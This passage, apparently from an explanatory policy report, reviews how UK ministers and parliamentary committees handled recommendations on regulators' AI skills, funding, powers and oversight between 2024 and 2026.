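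Parliament lacks the time to scrutinise regulators alone. Lord Cromwell, who had served on the committee, said that in theory every regulator should present its annual report to Parliament and answer questions on it, but that this "just does not happen". Even the number of regulators is uncertain. Lord Clement-Jones told peers that the Institute for Government counted 116, well above the National Audit Office's figure, and that some people believed there were as many as 200.

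Bishop (2024), in *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform*, supported the committee on skills, fees and pay scales but thought the plan for the office needed more work. Bishop found it unclear how the office would choose what to examine, and thought it might repeat the work of the National Audit Office, which had recently reported on financial, environmental and energy regulation. The office would succeed most easily in areas that MPs and peers already cared about, but would add most in areas they neglected. There it would have to interest the relevant select committees, not all of which pay much attention to regulators. AI in a small regulator's field could easily be one of the neglected areas.

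Two months after the committee reported, the Institute for Government proposed a regulatory oversight support unit instead of the committee's plan. Viscount Chandos, another member of the committee, admitted in the debate that he was torn between loyalty to that plan and wanting something practicable soon. Baroness Finn, a Conservative, agreed that regulators should answer more to Parliament but doubted that "yet another statutory body" would achieve this.

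### What ministers said in 2024

The Conservative government published its formal reply, *Government responses to proposals in House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee* (2024), on 16 May alongside a white paper, the Department for Business and Trade's *Smarter regulation* (2024). According to Hansard, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a minister in the Labour government that followed, later told the Lords that the reply proposed several non-statutory reforms and went some way towards some of the recommendations. Non-statutory reforms could not include the Office for Regulatory Performance, which would need an act of Parliament.

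The white paper promised a public register of regulators, which the committee had wanted. It also announced a Regulators Council for talks between regulators and government, and a framework for regulators to provide evidence of how they supported economic growth. The Department for Business and Trade's list of main reforms included nothing on pay or shared staff. Clement-Jones told peers that the growth framework did not "fit the bill" as a way of judging performance. That seems fair, because a regulator can help growth and still miss serious harm.

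Labour was in power by the time of the debate on 9 September. Jones said that ministers would "consider afresh" their approach to all these issues, which left the May reply largely out of date. She was still deciding how to proceed with the register.

The debate contained more about AI than the report did. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who advises an AI ethics institute at Oxford, said that the United States and China employed 75% of highly skilled AI workers, up from 58% in 2019. She cited an estimate that only 10,000 people in the world had the skills needed for new AI applications, which would leave 2,500 for all other countries combined. The 75% and 10,000 figures seem to come from different counts, so the 2,500 is unreliable, but few would dispute that competition for these workers was intense. She feared that regulators would have to pay enormous salaries or hand the work to companies,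 mostly based abroad. Her suggestions included graduate programmes, retraining professionals from related fields, and teaching digital skills to people who already knew a regulator's sector.

Cromwell asked what plans there were for regulators to get a full range of skills, perhaps by sharing them. Jones said that she agreed with Kidron's concerns and that the government would work with regulators to give them a skilled workforce, but she offered no measure on pay scales or sharing skills. Lord Holmes wanted a small AI authority to check whether existing regulators were competent to deal with AI and to look for gaps between them. Jones did not respond directly to that idea.

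Peers also asked about the Regulatory Innovation Office, which Labour's 2024 manifesto had proposed to speed up regulators' approval of new technologies and set targets for technology regulators. Hollick suggested that the government consider the committee's oversight office as part of the same plans, but Jones rejected combining the two. The Regulatory Innovation Office, led by DSIT, would mainly help innovative businesses in fields such as AI and quantum computing navigate regulation. It would not be the independent statutory body that the committee had recommended, and the Department for Business and Trade would work separately on regulators' performance and accountability.

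### Pay, pooling and oversight since 2024

Ministers do not appear to have given regulators a general exemption from civil service pay scales or set up the centres of excellence that the committee suggested. Statutory guidance of May 2024 listed "skilled and capable" among the behaviours expected of regulators, but it did not fund salaries.

Labour focused mainly on growth. In December 2024 the Prime Minister and two colleagues wrote to 17 regulators, asking each for five reforms to support growth, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026). The 17 included Ofcom, the ICO, the CMA and the medicines agency, but not the EHRC. An action plan in March 2025 set a target of cutting businesses' administrative costs from regulation by 25%. Ministers wanted faster decisions and suggested that companies might pay for "fast lanes". These could bring regulators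 some income, but the minister responsible acknowledged the risk that regulators would come to rely on it.

The Regulatory Innovation Office now exists, with Lord Willetts as chair. His evidence to the committee was mostly about helping products reach the market, for instance through sandboxes or by accepting medical devices that Canada has already approved. This is close to the role Jones described. Such measures might save a regulator some work, but they do not show whether it has enough staff.

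Oversight has changed more than pay or pooling, though ministers still do most of it. In October 2025 the Department for Business and Trade published a dashboard of regulators' performance indicators, and cabinet ministers are supposed to hold regulators to their promises in regular reviews. Dame Julia Black, an Oxford law professor, told the committee that some departments might be too involved in regulation to judge it independently, and she wanted Parliament to do more. The National Audit Office had found that nearly half of the regulators it surveyed did not know how their department defined growth, so it is unclear what a review would measure them against.

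The committee welcomed the dashboard and said Parliament should hold ministers and regulators to account, but it did not repeat its call for an Office for Regulatory Performance. None of its 2026 recommendations dealt with pay, skills or pooled staff. Its closest proposal was for more "lead regulators", which give a company with a large project one point of contact but do not share specialists. The change of emphasis may be partly due to turnover on the committee, since none of the 12 members behind the 2024 report was still on it.

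## What did ministers do about the language model report, and are regulators better equipped now?

The Conservative government put off most of the Communications and Digital Committee's recommendations on regulators, though it flatly rejected none of them. Michelle Donelan (2024), then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, sent the government response to Baroness Stowell on 17 April 2024, about two weeks after the normal deadline, and it was published on 2 May. Donelan welcomed peers' support for the White Paper's approach and agreed that it was too early for a law aimed only at language models. She was much vaguer about what regulators would get and when.

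### The response to each recommendation

Ministers answered the recommendations in groups and rarely stated whether they accepted a particular one, so the verdicts in this table involve some interpretation.

| What the committee wanted | Verdict | What ministers offered |
|---|---|---|
| More staff for the central support and coordination teams, and a progress update | Accepted in principle | A steering committee, formal coordination structures and an update in the spring |
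| Standard powers for the main regulators to gather information and audit AI | Deferred | A review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits |
| Sanctions that deter serious wrongdoing | Not answered | Nothing specific |
| Guidance on issues outside any one sector | Partly accepted | Initial guidance in February 2024, with updates planned by summer |
| A Law Commission review of liability | Not taken up | Work with other legal experts |
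| Mandatory safety tests for high-risk models | Deferred | Binding measures at some point in the future |
| Accredited standards and auditors | Partly accepted | Support for industry-led standards, but nothing on auditors |

Donelan said that DSIT was building the central functions "iteratively" and had deliberately started with the risk team. Formal structures for coordinating regulators would come next. The committee had asked for the response to include an update on staffing, but she gave no new figure to replace the 23 staff DSIT had reported earlier.

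DSIT's guidance did not quite match the request either. It explained how regulators could use their existing powers on AI and encouraged them to work together. Advice on using existing powers doesn't help much with problems such as bias and accuracy, which no regulator was directly responsible for.

Ministers were most candid about liability. Their early findings were that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks that arose when a developer trained the model, and that existing law often made it hard to hold the developer to account. BT had told the committee much the same. But Donelan did not refer the matter to the Law Commission or set a date for clarifying the law. She promised only an update by the end of 2024 on new responsibilities for developers of the most capable models.

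She also agreed that voluntary safety commitments would not be enough forever, and expected every country to legislate once it understood the risks better. That is reasonable, but it left the government without the power to recall a dangerous model in the meantime.

### The £10 million for regulators

On 6 February 2024, four days after the committee's report, the government announced £10 million to "jumpstart regulators' AI capabilities". The money was part of its long-planned reply to the White Paper consultation, so it was probably not a reaction to the committee. *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (Tarran, 2024) asked whether the money would satisfy critics who thought ministers had been "too slow" to equip regulators. By April the funding had become the government's main answer on resources.

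Donelan said the fund would help regulators develop research and practical tools for monitoring AI in fields including telecoms, healthcare, finance and education. She did not name recipients or amounts, or say what the money had bought. She accepted that the fund was not a "fix all" solution. Ministers were exploring whether to give regulators more flexibility on pay for specialists, as the government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, had recommended. The Industry and Regulators Committee had made a similar suggestion in February.

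The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" that May. That seems right, since sharing it equally among 90 regulators would give each about £110,000, enough to employ one or two specialists for a year. Ministers could have got more from the money by concentrating it on a few regulators, but most would then have received nothing. According to Donelan, the government had put ten times as much into the AI Safety Institute.

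### The letters of May 2024

Stowell (2024) answered Donelan on 2 May, the day the response came out. Most of her criticism was about copyright, on which she called the government's record "inadequate and deteriorating". She did not mention regulators' staff, budgets or audit powers, which is a little surprising because her committee had said three months earlier that the White Paper depended on the teams supporting regulators. She may have focused on copyright because ministers had conceded least on it.

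Stowell's most relevant point was about regulatory capture, which happens when companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them. She warned that officials increasingly relied on outside technical experts to set standards and policy, and that this could entrench the largest companies. She wanted safeguards that went beyond declarations of interest. A regulator with no specialists faces the same risk, because it has few ways to check what an outside expert tells it.

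In her reply of 16 May, Donelan (2024) said the government had reduced this dependence by hiring its own experts, especially at the AI Safety Institute. She added that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine regulation. It would share findings that could be useful to Ofcom or the ICO, but would not carry out investigations for them. She also cited a bill to give the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over digital markets. Parliament published her letter on 23 May, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the Conservatives lost office before the end-of-year update was due.

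### Labour's plans

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after its publication. The committee had sent its last letter in the inquiry to Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, on 29 October, and UK Parliament lists no reply to it.

Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former government chief scientific adviser, answered for Labour. *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (Vallance, 2024) records his plan for a new law to bind the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, while existing "expert regulators" would continue to deal with AI in their own sectors. In reply to Baroness Healy, who had raised regulators' skills, he said the new Regulatory Innovation Office would help to provide them. He said some regulators had already run trials, including a joint one on AI in the nuclear industry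 by the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency. He gave no figures for staff or money.

His answer on safety tests was harder to follow. He promised binding requirements and a statutory basis for the AI Safety Institute, yet he thought voluntary testing was the right model. Perhaps the new law would have covered other duties, such as transparency, and left the tests voluntary, but he didn't explain. The law never appeared, and the institute still has no statutory basis. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he had seen no reason to change its design.

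The committee returned to regulators in February 2025, in a report on why promising AI and creative technology companies struggle to grow in the UK. According to MLex's summary, *UK AI regulators need resources and government clarity, lawmakers' report says* (2025), peers again wanted the digital regulators fully resourced and asked the government to clarify the aims of the Regulatory Innovation Office. In 2024 the committee had wanted capable regulators mainly to prevent harm, but now it also wanted them to give companies quick, competent answers. The request about the office was fair, since Vallance had credited it with improving regulators' skills while another minister had described it mainly as a guide for innovative businesses.

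Ministers had already promised to talk to regulators about their future capacity before the next spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. They made the promise in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals by the technology investor Matt Clifford. At least one regulator never had that conversation.

### Staff and money in 2026

That regulator was the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). Its chair, Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson, discussed its funding in evidence on 4 February 2026, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). In 2012 the government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to perform its legal duties. The budget had not changed since, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. She expected a small increase in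 the coming financial year. The EHRC had meanwhile taken on extra work, such as reporting on the gender pay gap.

Stephenson was less worried about the EHRC's powers. It can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but it often lacks the people and money to do so. It recently supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded the case himself, but the EHRC's budget is too small to support many AI cases.

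She also gave an example from the benefits system, where there is less regulation. HM Revenue and Customs had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases it identified, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had returned across the Irish land border, which the data did not show. Stephenson wanted to do more work on social security if the EHRC had the money. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed out the same gap to peers in 2023.

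Ofcom was in a much better position. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, told the same hearing that it had the resources to keep up with AI, including around 100 technology experts and 60 experts in AI and machine learning. The committee's 2023 table had also given Ofcom 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. That could mean no growth in more than two years, although the new figure may leave out data scientists, whom the old one included. Three weeks later, Narayan told the committee that Ofcom's hiring of machine learning engineers had risen very significantly, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He gave no numbers. Parliament does not appear to have repeated the survey of all ten regulators, so it is hard to tell how many of those with zeros in the 2023 table have since hired experts.

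The financial regulators had plenty of data scientists in 2023, but in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised them for waiting to see how AI developed. If the criticism was fair, technical staff are not enough when a regulator's leaders are reluctant to use its powers. The Bank of England's deputy governors would probably deny being reluctant. Breeden and Woods (2026) wrote to ministers on 1 April that AI had been an area of focus for several years.

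Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services* summarises their letter. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on how banks should manage their models already took AI into account, and the authority planned to build on them in 2026 and raise AI in its regular talks with firms. The regulators also cited a 2022 survey whose respondents saw no particular regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. The survey is useful evidence that the rules do not obstruct banks, but it provides very little evidence about whether they protect customers.

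### New powers, and the gaps between them

Several regulators have gained powers since 2024, and the ICO's are probably the most relevant. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it will be able to compel witnesses to answer questions and require a company to pay a third party for a technical report on its AI system. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that these reports would show how companies build and test their models, including for bias. The power to require them is close to the audit power that the Lords committee recommended, and it partly avoids the shortage of staff because the ICO need not write every report itself.

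The CMA also received its new powers over digital markets through an act passed in May 2024. Ofcom can impose large fines under the Online Safety Act and ask a court to restrict access to a service, although Breeze said in February that Ofcom had not yet tested the second power.

Parliament gave each of these regulators powers through a separate law, whereas the committee had wanted a standard set of powers for all the main regulators. A regulator that happened to have no bill before Parliament gained no powers this way, so the gap in powers between the big digital regulators and the rest may well have grown.

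Even the well-equipped regulators lack some important powers. None of the three at the February hearing can refuse approval for an AI product before its release. Breeze said that Ofcom has no power over legal disinformation unless it is covered by the rules on content harmful to children, and that he knew of no other UK body that did. Some chatbots also fell outside the Online Safety Act because they involved neither contact between users nor live search. Ministers used the Crime and Policing Bill to seek powers to close that gap.

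Ministers were much less systematic about looking for other gaps in regulators' powers and remits. In 2024 the Conservative government had promised to review them. On 25 February 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had done so. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, he replied that he had not seen "a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. The government preferred to start from particular harms, such as those to children online, and then check whether the law covered them. He could not tell her whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own powers.

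Starting from known harms directs attention to people who are already suffering, but it depends on somebody noticing the harm first. A parent may well realise that a chatbot has encouraged a child to self-harm, whereas a rejected job applicant may have no idea there is anything to report.

### Plans from 19 regulators

Labour made its main request to regulators on 28 January 2026, when the technology and business secretaries asked 19 of them to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). The 19 included six of the ten regulators that the Lords committee had questioned, among them the ICO, the CMA and the medicines agency, but not Ofcom or the EHRC. The ministers had chosen sectors where they thought AI had most potential, whereas the EHRC deals with discrimination rather than a particular sector.

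The written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) gives May 2026 as the deadline for the plans. The regulators must then report each year on how their approach has enabled innovation and growth from AI. Annual reports are an improvement on occasional letters from a committee, but these will be about growth, whereas Birtwistle had suggested reporting on the White Paper's principles. A regulator could satisfy ministers' request by approving products quickly, without showing whether it could inspect one properly.

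In its plan, published on 29 May, the ICO (2026) reported progress on its AI and biometrics strategy and set out work for the following year. The strategy aims to give companies more certainty about the rules and to raise standards in automated decision-making.

The Regulatory Innovation Office also runs a new AI capability fund, which Narayan presented in February as a way to help regulators keep up with people who use AI to cause harm. He worried that offenders were automating faster than the authorities. Parallel Parliament (2026) records Baroness Lloyd saying in the debate of 4 June that the office's funds supported pilots, sandboxes and new routes through regulation. For example, the medicines agency was developing an AI tool to analyse how drugs interact in patients with heart disease. That could help its staff assess medicines faster, but examining an AI system that somebody else has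 built is a different skill. Lloyd did not say how many specialists regulators had or needed.

Healthcare has moved further than most fields. In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026). This could matter a great deal to the medicines agency, which was already short of capacity in 2023, though accepting the recommendations doesn't guarantee funding for them. Regulators have also continued to coordinate, and the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum made AI a priority in their 2026–27 work plan, according to MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026).

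### Pressure from other committees

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), going much further than the Lords committee had in 2024. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said a single AI regulator should set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

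The regulators had been lukewarm about this in February. Stephenson said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly and help them work together. Breeze wanted any coordinating body to leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Regulators have an obvious interest in keeping their responsibilities, but Stephenson's point is strong. A new regulator would need the same scarce specialists as the existing ones and could take years to set up.

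In their November reply, ministers did not take up the idea and again emphasised the existing regulators. Narayan (2026) was slightly more open in a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, writing that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond to AI and was considering the full range of possible interventions.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, found that the government lacked statutory powers to access models. It also listed gaps in the power to stop a dangerous system, mandatory incident reporting, and liability. The Lords committee had raised liability and the power to stop a model almost three years earlier.

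In April 2024 Donelan agreed with peers that the UK should not delay action at home while it waited for international consensus. But the Labour government now puts international agreement first, and Business Quarter reports that it hopes to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a deal.
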